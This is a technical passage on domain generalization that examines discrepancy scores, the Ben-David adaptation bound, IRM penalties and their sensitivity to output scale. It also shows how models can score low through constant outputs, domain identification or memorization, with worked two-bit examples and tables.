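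Such small distances are hard to measure. An accuracy of 52.5% is two standard errors above chance only once there are about 1,600 held-out inputs. More data also can't remove every error. Finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general, so people train one by ordinary means and hope it comes close. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010) that this gives only a lower bound on the distance, since a domain classifier may do no better than chance even when a better one could tell the domains apart.

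### All features, or one class at a time

Both scores can compare all the features from one domain with all those from another, or compare them separately within each class. *Domain Generalization via Multidomain Discriminant Analysis* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compares them within each class, averaging the squared MMD over every class and every pair of training domains. With a characteristic kernel, this average is zero exactly when every class has the same feature distribution in every training domain.

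In the two-bit problem, the score works only if it compares features within each class. Suppose one model's only feature is the stable bit and another's is the color bit. Each bit is +1 for half the inputs in every domain, including the test domain, so comparing all the features gives both models a perfect score of zero. Among inputs with label +1, however, the stable bit is +1 for 75% in every domain, while the color bit is +1 for 90% in one training domain and 80% in the other. The within-class distance is therefore 0 for the stable model and 0.2 for the color model, and computing it requires only the training domains.

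Comparing domains within each class requires labels, so it can't use unlabelled inputs from the new domain. It also still penalizes a useful feature like age, because at a hospital with older patients, both the sick and the healthy tend to be older.

### The bound and its three terms

The theorem concerns a source domain, from which the labelled training data come, and a target domain, where the model will be used. It fixes a representation and a class of possible final classifiers. In the 2010 version, any classifier in that class satisfies

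target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + joint error

The joint error is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach. With finite samples, the bound has another term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The proof compares the chosen classifier h with the classifier h\* that achieves the joint error.

1. On the target domain, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Its target error is therefore at most h\*'s target error plus their rate of disagreement there.
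2. The rate of disagreement on the target domain exceeds the rate on the source domain by at most half the distance.
3. On the source domain, two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the bound. Because of step 2, the distance must account for every set of inputs on which two classifiers can disagree. The 2007 version used the ordinary domain-classifier distance, which can be smaller. In the two-bit problem, one linear classifier can predict from the stable bit and another from the color bit, so they disagree exactly when the bits differ. The distance in the 2010 bound is therefore 0.1 for the two training domains, even though no linear domain classifier gives a distance above 0.05. The theorem doesn't directly apply to MMD, which would need its own bound.

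The source error can be estimated from labelled training data alone. Estimating the distance requires inputs from the target domain but no labels, and estimating the joint error requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that with enough target labels to estimate the joint error accurately, there would be no need to adapt a source classifier. When the target domain is unseen, only the source error can be estimated.

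The next table shows the bound for three models in the two-bit problem, with the first training domain as source and the test domain as target. The model that keeps both bits makes the same predictions as ERM, which are based on color.

| Features kept | Source error | ½ × distance | Joint error | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
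| Color bit only | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Stable bit only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The full bound ranks the stable model first. But without target labels we can't compute the joint error, so we can add up only the first two terms, which come to 0.50, 0.10 and 0.25. The color model has the lowest sum, although it is wrong 90% of the time on the target domain. Leaving out the joint error changes the ranking because that error depends on the features each model keeps, so it can't be treated as a constant.

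That dependence may explain why the theory looked better in its early tests. In their 2010 paper, Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, and used them to judge whether reviews of clothing were positive. Error rose with the source domain's distance from the clothing reviews. The joint error was negligible, presumably because words of praise mean much the same whatever the product. These experiments varied the source domain under a fixed representation, whereas model selection compares different representations on the same domains.

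The 2007 paper varied the representation. Its task was to label the parts of speech in biomedical abstracts after training on financial news, and it estimated the distance between the two domains from one million words of unlabelled text. The accuracies below follow from the distances.

| Representation | Training loss | Distance | Domain-classifier accuracy | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
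| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 94.9% | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 55.3% | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning describes features by how often they occur alongside features common to both kinds of text. It had the lowest distance and error. The random projection's distance was almost as low, but its error was more than twice that of the original features, from which a classifier could identify the right domain 95% of the time. (A sentence in the paper gives the opposite result, contradicting the paper's own table.) The training loss was enough to reveal the bad representation here, but it isn't enough in the two-bit problem.

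### Matching features with swapped labels

Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which both computable terms are zero and the target error is 100%. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The simple rule of predicting 1 only between −½ and 1½ classifies both domains perfectly.

Now suppose the representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no classifier can tell them apart and MMD is zero for any kernel. But the label is 1 in the upper half of this range for the source and in the lower half for the target. Any prediction is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two errors always add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target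 input.

The joint error was 0 on the original inputs, but the representation raised it to 1. Two domains that share a labelling rule on the raw inputs may therefore not share one on the features. To address this, Zhao and colleagues prove another upper bound, which replaces the joint error with the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. This bound is easier to interpret, but measuring that difference, like measuring the joint error, requires target labels.

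The color bit seems less contrived than this example because it is the same feature in every domain, whereas the representation here treats the two domains differently. The color bit's distribution never changes, yet its joint error between the first training domain and the test domain is also 1.

### When classes are more common in one domain than another

Matching features causes a different problem when class frequencies differ. Suppose 10% of the patients at one hospital have a disease and 50% at another. If a model's only feature is a perfect test for the disease, a domain classifier can use the difference in test results to reach 70% accuracy, so the model has a distance of 0.8 even though it makes no mistakes.

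Zhao and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. For two classes, and for any classifier built on the features,

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (class distance − feature distance)²

whenever the class distance is at least as large as the feature distance. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The class distance compares how common the classes are in the two domains, and the feature distance compares the features. The reason for the bound is that predictions depend only on features, so the predicted class frequencies can't differ between domains by more than the features do. If the true frequencies differ by more than that, the classifier must make errors.

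For the two hospitals, the class distance is 0.383. If the features match perfectly, the errors at the two hospitals must add up to at least ½ × 0.383², or 0.073. The true minimum is much higher. With matching features, the classifier predicts the disease equally often at both hospitals, and its error at each is at least the gap between the predicted and actual frequencies. These gaps add up to at least 0.4, so a classifier that is perfect at the first hospital will be wrong about at least 40% of patients at the second.

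*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that when class frequencies differ between domains, methods that match features while minimizing source error are "fundamentally flawed", and states that better alignment means worse joint error. The theorem shows only that the minimum possible joint error rises with alignment. A model whose error is well above that minimum could still improve as its features become more alike.

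Zhao and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They trained networks to recognize digits in one dataset while making its features hard to distinguish from those of another. They did this for four pairings of three datasets with different class frequencies. Accuracy on the target dataset rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept rising. The different class frequencies may not have caused the decline, since swapped labels would also produce it.

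*DIRL* (2020), a paper on transferring models from simulation to the real world, treats swapped labels and unequal class frequencies as separate limitations of feature matching. The lower bound covers only unequal frequencies. In the swapped-label example, both classes are equally common in both domains, so the bound is zero even though the errors add up to 1. Unequal frequencies are easier to spot when choosing a model, because one can count the labels in each training domain. Comparing features within each class removes the penalty on the perfect test, but the class frequencies in the unseen domain remain unknown.

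### Good accuracy on a domain that looks different

A model can also generalize well when the discrepancy is high. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) illustrates this with a diagram of points in a plane. One straight line separates the two classes in both domains, and another separates the source points from the target points. If horizontal position determines the class and vertical position determines the domain, a classifier trained on the source learns to use horizontal position and is equally accurate on the target. The source error and joint error are zero, but the discrepancy is 2, the highest possible. The bound on the target error is therefore 1, which no classifier can exceed.

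A domain classifier can use any difference between the domains, whether or not the final classifier uses it. In photographs, it might detect the resolution of the camera. Two models with identical predictions can therefore have very different scores. If one model keeps the vertical position but gives it no weight, and another discards it, the first has a distance of 2 and the second a distance of 0.

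Real networks seem to resemble the diagram. Vedantam and colleagues trained roughly 12,000 ERM models and found that the bounds were loose because the distances were large, while the joint errors were mostly small. A single classifier could have worked for both domains even though the features made it easy to tell which domain an input came from. They conclude that low divergence "seems neither sufficient nor necessary for generalization".

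### From the training domains to an unseen one

Every distance so far has been between a training domain and the domain of use. When the domain of use is unseen, a discrepancy score can only compare the training domains with each other, and the Ben-David bound doesn't cover that comparison. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, try to connect the two kinds of distance by considering mixtures of the training domains. A mixture is the distribution of inputs that results from picking a training domain at random, with fixed probabilities, and then drawing an input from it.

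They first show that if no two training domains are further apart than some distance, no two mixtures of them are either. The probability that a mixture assigns to any set of features is a weighted average of the training domains' probabilities, so the gap between two mixtures is an average of gaps between training domains. If the unseen domain lies close to some mixture, its distance to any training domain is at most

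distance to the nearest mixture + largest distance between two training domains

This condition makes a low score on the training domains informative about the unseen domain. The score measures only the second term. In the two-bit problem with both bits as features, the second term is 0.1. The nearest mixture to the test domain is the training domain with color noise 0.2, at a distance of 0.7. The other training domain is at a distance of 0.8, which is the sum of 0.7 and 0.1.

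Albuquerque and colleagues prove that the error on the unseen domain is at most the sum of four terms: a weighted average of the training errors, the distance from the unseen domain to the nearest mixture of training domains, the largest distance between training domains, and the difference between the labelling rules. If the labelling rule is the same everywhere and the unseen domain is a mixture of the training domains, only the average training error and the largest distance between training domains remain.

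The bound's discrepancy term, which appears to justify choosing models by the discrepancy between training domains, isn't needed when the unseen domain is a mixture of those domains with the same labelling rule. A model's error on the mixture is exactly the weighted average of its training-domain errors, however different those domains look. If the unseen domain is only close to a mixture, the only extra term needed is its distance to that mixture. The proof starts with an inequality of this form and adds the training discrepancy later, when it compares the unseen domain with each training domain separately. A model's error on its worst training domain is the most its error can be on any mixture, so someone confident that the next domain will be a mixture should look at that error.

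A low training discrepancy could still help indirectly, if features that hide the differences between training domains also bring the unseen domain closer to them. Albuquerque and colleagues found some evidence of this on PACS. They trained networks to make the training domains hard to tell apart, then estimated the distances between domains using classifiers made of 100 decision trees and 500 images per domain. Their method reduced most distances between training domains compared with ERM, except when photographs were the unseen domain. In most cases it also brought the unseen domain closer to the training domains, without using any of the unseen domain's images in training. Accuracy was higher than ERM's on unseen paintings, cartoons and sketches, but lower on unseen photographs (88.1% against 90.0%).

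The experiment has only four hidden domains, and these accuracies come from models chosen by their performance on the hidden domain. When Albuquerque and colleagues used source validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, their method's average accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.6%. Because the experiment compares two training methods, it also doesn't show that the lowest-discrepancy model among many candidates would be a good choice.

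How close an unseen domain is to a mixture of training domains depends partly on which domains are in the training data. Albuquerque and colleagues therefore recommend collecting diverse domains, and *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) suggests strong data augmentation as an alternative. For a fixed representation, adding a training domain cannot increase the distance from the unseen domain to the nearest mixture. It also cannot reduce the largest distance between training domains, so the discrepancy score may get worse as the training data get better. Albuquerque and colleagues held out the Caltech-101 images from VLCS, a benchmark of four photo collections. Removing a second collection, VOC2007, from the training data lowered ERM's accuracy on the held-out images from 97.9% to 84.7%, and their own method's from 95.5% to 81.8%.

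A mixture contains only inputs that already occur in some training domain. A clinic that takes patients from the areas of two training hospitals and uses the same equipment could be a mixture of them. But if its scanner produced images halfway between theirs in brightness, it would not be a mixture, because neither hospital has images of that brightness. It could then be close to a mixture only if the model's features don't depend on brightness.

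The test domain's labels also have to fit the mixture of training domains. With the color bit as the only feature, the test domain is at distance zero from the training domains, and the failure comes entirely from the bound's term for the labelling rules. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) extends the mixture argument to the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which reveals the difference. Color agrees with the label for 80% to 90% of inputs in any mixture of the two training domains, but for only 10% in the test domain. Detecting this still requires labels from the test domain.

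## How rescaling a model changes the scores

Multiplying all of a model's outputs by the same positive number doesn't change its predicted classes. Outputs of 0.09 and 0.9 have the same sign, so a binary classifier that predicts by sign assigns them the same class, and doubling every output of a multi-class network leaves the largest one largest. The IRM penalty and MMD do change with the scale of the outputs, so two candidates with identical predictions can have very different scores.

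### One predictor at several scales

Take the ERM predictor f from the original two-bit problem and multiply its output by a positive number c. This turns E[f²] into c²E[f²] and E[fY] into cE[fY], so the penalty becomes

sum over training domains of c²(c·E[f²] − E[fY])²

At c = 0.5, the slopes in the two training domains are −0.167 and −0.115, and their squares add up to 0.041. The table gives the result for other values of c and for the invariant predictor.

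| Multiplier c | Penalty, ERM | Penalty, invariant predictor | Mean training loss, ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.55 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.0036 | 0 | 0.218 |
| 0.5 | 0.041 | 0.0078 | 0.288 |
| 0.1 | 0.0052 | 0.0010 | 0.446 |
| 0.01 | 0.00006 | 0.00001 | 0.494 |

ERM gets about 90% of the test inputs wrong in every row. Halving its output raises the penalty elevenfold, but dividing the output by 100 makes the penalty 57 times smaller. Any multiplier below about 0.08 gives ERM a better score than it had without rescaling.

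The invariant predictor has the lower penalty in every row, but real candidates differ in output size. ERM at full size has a lower penalty than the invariant predictor at half size, and ERM at a hundredth of its size has a lower penalty than the invariant predictor at a tenth. Penalties of models with different output sizes therefore can't be compared directly.

Logistic loss has the same problem. The slope is then the average of the output times the gap between the predicted probability and the label. That gap is never larger than 1, so the penalty in each domain is at most the square of the average absolute output and vanishes as outputs shrink.

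Trained networks can differ greatly in the size of their outputs. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) compares networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, to networks trained with squared error. Dividing the cross-entropy networks' outputs by about 15 matched their average size to that of the squared-error networks and removed 66% of the gap between two measures of confidence. The paper doesn't study invariance, but this result shows how much scale can affect a score.

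### The scaling ambiguity

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* uses the term "scaling ambiguity" for the freedom to shrink the features and enlarge the classifier's weights to match. Fixing the classifier at 1 removes this freedom, but the output as a whole can still shrink.

Shrinking the model also raises the training loss, which is part of the IRMv1 objective. For ERM, the loss rises from 0.218 to 0.494 as c falls from 1 to 0.01. A rule that selects on the penalty alone leaves out this increase. Including the loss helps only if the penalty weight is moderate. For any weight above about 156, ERM has a lower full objective at c = 0.01 than at c = 1, and Kamath and colleagues used a weight of one million.

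The distance penalty that Arjovsky and colleagues rejected depends on scale in the opposite direction. In one training domain of their example, a stable feature X₁ has variance 10, the label is X₁ plus noise of variance 10, and a spurious feature X₂ is the label plus noise of variance 1. The representation is X₁ and cX₂, and the classifier weights them 1 and 0, so it predicts X₁ for any c. The best weights for this domain are about 0.09 and 0.91/c.

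The next table gives three measures of how far the classifier is from optimal, all for squared loss. The second, which is the basis of the IRM penalty, is the squared violation of E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY].

| c | Squared distance to best classifier | Squared violation | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 | 9.09 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 | 9.09 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 | 9.09 |

Only the spurious feature's share of the distance approaches zero as c grows. The gap in the weight on X₁ remains, so the total levels off at 0.83. Still, the penalty falls as the representation carries more of the spurious feature, when it should rise. The violation doesn't have this fault, but it varies 10,000-fold between rows with the same predictions.

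### A penalty measured in units of loss

The last column is the penalty that Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, proposed as a repair. They weight the difference between the shared classifier w and a domain's best classifier wₑ by the Gram matrix E[ΦΦᵀ], which holds the average product of every pair of features:

(w − wₑ)ᵀ E[ΦΦᵀ] (w − wₑ)

For squared loss, this equals the excess loss, which is the loss of the shared classifier minus the lowest loss any linear classifier could reach on the same features in that domain. Rescaling the features and adjusting the classifier to match doesn't change it. Khezeli and colleagues also refit the shared classifier to the pooled data for each representation, so shrinking a model's features can't improve its score.

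They prove that, up to a constant factor, the IRM penalty lies between the excess loss times the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix and the excess loss times the largest. With a single output, the matrix is just the number E[f²]. For the half-squared loss of the two-bit problem, the relation is then exact:

IRM penalty in a domain = 2 × E[f²] × excess loss

Tiny outputs get a low penalty because of the factor E[f²]. The ERM model's excess losses in the two training domains total 0.0032. Dividing its output by 100 without refitting raises that total to 0.56 but lowers the IRM penalty almost to zero.

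The repair applies only to squared loss, and the repaired score still jumps at c = 0, because an arbitrarily faint copy of a spurious feature carries as much information as a strong one. The score also doesn't exclude the zero predictor. Khezeli and colleagues prove that, with enough sufficiently varied training domains, an invariant linear classifier either ignores the spurious features or is zero. If a predictor's output is treated as its only feature, the score also misses the two color-using predictors from the problem with label noise 0.1, because their slope is zero in both domains and so their excess loss is zero too. It would detect them if the two bits were treated as separate features, so the score depends on which layer is treated as the representation.

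The new penalty had mixed results when used in training. Its average accuracy on four DomainBed datasets with source validation was 76.8%, compared with 75.4% for IRMv1 and 77.0% for ERM. On Colored MNIST with domain 0.9 hidden and oracle selection, it reached 20.9%, compared with 63.3% for IRMv1. Khezeli and colleagues did not test whether the new penalty ranks trained models better.

### The scale of the task and of the weights

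Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, varied the scale of the problem instead of the model. They used a regression test from the original IRM paper, in which stable features cause the label and the label causes spurious features. In the original version, every coefficient of the best predictor is 1. They instead drew the true weights from Gaussian distributions with two scales, and compared IRM with ERM in four settings, with and without a hidden confounder under each of two kinds of noise. IRM did better than ERM in all four settings at a scale of 0.35, but worse in all four at 0.1.

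One suggested explanation is that IRM does badly when the best coefficients are far from the fixed classifier's value of 1. But that classifier multiplies the whole output, so the penalty is zero at the correct predictor however small its coefficients are. Another possible explanation is the balance between loss and penalty. If outputs and labels both shrink by a factor of s, the squared loss shrinks by s² and the penalty by s⁴, so a penalty with a fixed weight has less influence relative to the loss. The experiment can't isolate this effect, because smaller true weights also change the signal-to-noise ratio, but it does show that a result for IRM at one scale may not hold at another.

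Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyze the penalty when a model's weights are close to zero. They borrow a method from Landau's theory of phase transitions in physics, which describes a system near a transition by the lowest-order terms of its energy. Their simplest model multiplies one feature X by two weights in sequence, w and θ, so its coefficient is β = wθ. In each domain, the penalty is

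(E[X²]β² − E[XY]β)² = E[XY]²β² − 2E[XY]E[X²]β³ + E[X²]²β⁴

This is the rescaling formula again, with β in place of c. Since β is a product of two weights, the three terms are fourth, sixth and eighth order in the weights. Halving both weights when they are small therefore cuts the penalty to about a sixteenth. The part of the training loss that rewards learning the feature, −E[XY]wθ, is only second order, so it shrinks to a quarter.

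So when a spurious feature's coefficient is near zero, the loss outweighs the IRM penalty at any finite penalty weight. Wang and colleagues conclude that IRM can shrink the coefficient but can't stop the model from starting to learn the feature. MMD with a linear kernel adds a second-order term when the feature's mean differs between domains, so it can eliminate the feature at a finite penalty weight. Their experiments with small networks broadly agreed. Linear MMD suppressed the feature at a finite weight, while under IRM the feature's influence rose and fell irregularly as the weight increased.

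The analysis is about training, but it also matters for model selection, because a very low penalty may just reflect small weights. The ranking of models also depends on depth, because the effect of shrinking weights compounds across layers. In a ten-layer ReLU network with no biases or normalization, making every weight 10% smaller reduces the output to 35% of its size. Two candidates that differ only in weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, could get different penalties just because their outputs differ in scale.

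### Kernel width

Suppose every input from one domain has the feature value 0 and every input from another has the value 1. With the kernel exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two values, the squared MMD is 2 − 2e⁻¹, or 1.26. Dividing the features by 10 reduces it to 2 − 2e^(−0.01), or 0.02. A domain classifier can still separate the two domains perfectly if its threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.05.

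Stretching the features can also lower the score. The table adds a case where the features are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both domains, with mean 0 in one and 1 in the other.

| Features multiplied by | Squared MMD, single values | Squared MMD, normal distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.022 |
| Best domain-classifier accuracy at every scale | 100% | 69% |

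Shrinking makes all inputs nearly identical under the kernel. Stretching brings the kernel similarity of almost every pair close to zero, even for pairs from the same domain, so comparing the domains can detect little difference between them.

When features are small, the score falls with the square of their scale if the domains' means differ. Wang and colleagues show that it can fall with the fourth power or faster if the means are equal. The two bits have the same means in every domain, and shrinking them tenfold reduces the squared MMD between the training domains from 0.0006 to about 0.0000001.

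The usual remedy is to set the kernel's width to the median distance between pairs of inputs from the pooled data. The median scales with the features, so a uniform rescaling cancels out. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (Niv and Rabin, 2025) uses a median width to compare the features of trained networks. dalib, a domain adaptation library, bases the width on a running average of squared distances. PyTorch's *MaximumMeanDiscrepancy* instead has a fixed default width of 1.0, whatever the size of the features.

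Mixing kernel widths reduces the effect of scale but doesn't remove it. DomainBed's code adds up seven Gaussian kernels of the form exp(−g·d²), with g increasing from 0.001 to 1,000 by factors of ten. In the example with single values, the total falls from 7.5 to 3.5 when the features shrink tenfold. Wang and colleagues average kernels with five fixed widths from 0.1 to 10, and the score then falls from 0.95 to 0.17.

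Median widths have their own weaknesses. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017) note in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* that little theory explains why the median rule often works. According to *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016), the rule fails when the domains differ at a different scale from the data's overall variation. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) explains that the square of the median width is roughly twice the total variance of the features.

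A large feature unrelated to the domain can therefore hide a small one that identifies it. For example, one feature could again be 0 in one domain and 1 in the other, while a second feature has the same normal distribution in both. If the squared width is exactly twice the total variance, the squared MMD is 0.41 when the second feature has standard deviation 1 but only 0.006 when it has standard deviation 10, even though the first feature distinguishes the domains perfectly in both cases.

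The number of features also affects the squared MMD. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) gives an example with Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel in which the squared MMD falls exponentially with the number of features at the median width, but much more slowly with a wider kernel. A network with 2,048 features could therefore appear better aligned than one with 512 just because it has more features.

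### What a domain classifier depends on instead

Rescaling doesn't change the best accuracy of an unrestricted linear domain classifier, because multiplying its weights by 10 makes up for features a tenth of the size. Decision trees can compensate by moving their thresholds. Regularization prevents full compensation because it penalizes large weights. Wang and colleagues derive the effect for a linear domain classifier with squared loss and a penalty on its weights. By their formula, with centered feature values of 0 and 1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the classifier removes 96% of the loss it could remove without the penalty. With features a tenth of the size, it removes only 20%. Its accuracy is still 100% because its outputs have the right sign, so in this example rescaling would change a score based on the classifier's loss but not one based on its accuracy.

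Rescaling the features can affect how a classifier trains even without regularization. In ordinary gradient descent on a linear classifier, features a tenth of the size produce gradients a tenth of the size, and each change in a weight then has a tenth of the effect on the output. Learning is therefore about 100 times slower, so a classifier stopped after a fixed number of steps may miss a difference it would have found with more steps.

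The classifier's capacity is a separate choice. A linear classifier can miss part of the difference between domains, as it did in the two-bit problem. A very flexible one can memorize which inputs came from which domain, so only its accuracy on held-out inputs is informative.

### Making the scores comparable

Trying to fix the IRM penalty by giving all models outputs of the same size can reverse the ranking. If the ERM and invariant predictors in the original two-bit problem are both rescaled to a mean squared output of 1, ERM's penalty is 0.13 and the invariant predictor's is 0.50. The invariant predictor is right only 75% of the time and should make smaller predictions, so scaling its outputs up to ±1 makes it overconfident.

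A better method is to fit one multiplier per model, the one that minimizes its loss on pooled held-out data from the training domains. This returns the two predictors to c = 1 and to penalties of 0.0036 and 0, whatever size they start at. For a network with several classes, the multiplier corresponds to the softmax temperature, which controls how confident the predicted probabilities are. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) shows that rescaling the features has the same effect as changing the temperature if the final layer has no bias. If it has one, the multiplier has to apply to the complete outputs, including the bias.

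Another option is to find the best multiplier in each domain separately and compare them. For ERM they are 1.07 and 0.92, a ratio of 1.16, and rescaling the outputs doesn't change this ratio. The ratio is undefined for the zero predictor, so that predictor can't be chosen by default. The color-using predictors with zero penalty still get the best possible ratio, 1.

For MMD, each model's features should be put on a common scale computed from all the training domains together. Normalizing each domain separately could give a feature that is 0 in one domain and 1 in another the same value in both, which would erase the difference being measured. The kernel width should be set by the same rule for every model, and results at several widths would show whether the ranking depends on that rule. Domain classifiers should have the same architecture and amount of data for every model, but regularization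 should be tuned for each one, and training should continue until held-out loss stops improving.

All candidates should also be scored on the same held-out inputs. The simplest MMD estimate includes each input's similarity to itself, which inflates the score in small samples. Wang and colleagues used this estimate with at most 128 inputs per domain. For the two-bit features and the kernel used earlier, the inflation at 128 inputs per domain averages about 0.007, more than ten times the true squared MMD between the training domains.

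## Low scores from models that have learned no invariance

A model can get a good (low) score without having learned anything that holds across domains, even when all candidates are scored on a common scale. Source validation accuracy may or may not reveal the problem, depending on how the model got its low score.

### Constant outputs

If a model gives every input the same features, every pair of inputs has a kernel similarity of 1, so the squared MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 at any kernel width. A domain classifier using those features can do no better than chance. Both results hold when the domains are compared within each class. If the model's output is always zero, its IRM penalty is also zero.

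Other constants can have a positive IRM penalty. With logistic loss, the slope for a constant output c is c times the gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency of the class. Suppose again that 10% of patients at one hospital have a disease and 50% at another. A model that gives every patient a 30% chance has a penalty of 0.057. One that gives every patient a 50% chance outputs zero, so its penalty is zero, although it fits the pooled data worse.

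*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* points out that random predictions also satisfy the definition of invariance. The IRM penalty is stricter, since a model that outputs +1 or −1 at random in the two-bit problem has a penalty of 1 per domain. But shrinking the outputs to +0.1 and −0.1 reduces the penalty to 0.0001.

Source validation accuracy is enough to detect constant and random models when there are two classes that are about equally common, since both models score about 50%. For a disease that affects 2% of patients, a model that always predicts "no disease" is 98% accurate, so accuracy should be computed for each class and then averaged.

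Training can gradually push a model towards constant features. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) added a penalty on the statistical dependence between features and domain. Their version of Colored MNIST gives each digit a different random color in each domain. As the penalty weight approached 1, the features became indistinguishable across all domains, including an unseen one, and the error was 9% on both training and unseen domains. A low score is supposed to indicate this result. With a larger weight, the features collapsed and training error rose, so the drop in training accuracy would have shown when to stop increasing the weight.

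An untrained network can also have a low penalty, since it hasn't yet learned to use color. A rule that picks the checkpoint with the lowest penalty could therefore pick the untrained network, and some calibration rules have the same flaw.

### A different constant for each domain

A model can also have a zero IRM penalty by identifying each input's domain and predicting that domain's most common class. If the features identify the domain, no feature value occurs in two domains, so the definition of invariance imposes no constraint.

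Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a version of Colored MNIST to test whether a model that has learned no invariance can still score low. One class makes up 90% of the first training domain and 10% of the second, and color gives information about both domain and label. With labels +1 and −1, an idealized model that identifies the domain perfectly and ignores everything else would output 0.8 in the first domain and −0.8 in the second. E[f²] and E[fY] are then both 0.64 in each domain, so the IRM penalty and the risk variance are both zero.

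Source validation accuracy is higher for this model than for one that uses shape alone, at 90% versus 75%. But in the test domain, where the classes are equally common, this model would do no better than chance. Discrepancy scores would show the problem, because a domain classifier can identify every input's domain from the model's features.

In the actual dataset, color identifies the domain only imperfectly. Guo and colleagues varied the strength of the association and found that IRM's test accuracy fell sharply once color was more reliable than shape. Balancing the classes within each domain did not solve the problem, but adding a penalty that matched the features within each class improved accuracy significantly.

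### Memorized training data

Memorization lowers the IRM penalty regardless of which features a model uses. The margin m of a training example is the model's output times the label, which is +1 or −1, so m is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If the output is scaled by a multiplier, the slope of the loss with respect to that multiplier is −m/(1 + eᵐ) when the multiplier is 1. If a model fits every training example in a domain with the same margin, the slope for the whole domain is the same.

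| Margin | Loss | Slope | Squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.27 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.13 | −0.24 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.033 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | −0.00045 | 0.0000002 |

With squared error, the slope is exactly zero when every output equals its label.

Lin, Dong and colleagues prove a general version in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*. If a model has zero loss on every training example, no other classifier on its features can do better in any training domain, because loss cannot be negative. The model therefore solves the original IRM problem, even if it uses spurious features. It also minimizes the IRMv1 and V-REx objectives.

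Logistic loss never reaches zero, but *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* covers small positive losses. If the total training loss is at most δ, and the slope changes by at most L per unit change in the multiplier, the squared slope in each domain is at most 2Lδ. If the slope were steeper, some other multiplier would give a negative loss, which is impossible. The bound is loose: for two domains with a margin of 10, it gives 0.0045, while the true value is 0.0000002. But it applies to any model with a low training loss, including one that relies on a spurious feature that is almost always right in training.

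Lin and colleagues observed the effect in networks trained with plain ERM on Colored MNIST. They computed the penalties during training without optimizing them, and measured how often swapping the color of a test image changed a network's prediction. Color dependence and the penalties rose together at first. The penalties then fell towards zero as the networks memorized the data, but swapping the color still changed 60% to 80% of predictions. The penalties approached zero sooner in larger networks and with less data. A low penalty is therefore not good evidence of invariance, even when the model was not trained to minimize the penalty.

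Training with the penalty doesn't prevent memorization. Lin and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images with IRMv1 and different amounts of weight decay, then tested them on a domain where the color relation was reversed.

| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 21.8% |
| 0.001 | 86.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.01 | 65.3% | 49.8% |
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 50.4% |

No rule based on shape and color can match more than about 85% of the training labels, so the networks in the first two rows must have memorized some labels. The strongest weight decay stopped the memorization, but the network then learned almost nothing. With the usual 50,000 images and a weight decay of 0.001, test accuracy was 67.5%. Lin and colleagues' own method, which replaces the single classifier in the penalty with a probability distribution over classifiers, reached 66.4% with 10,000 images.

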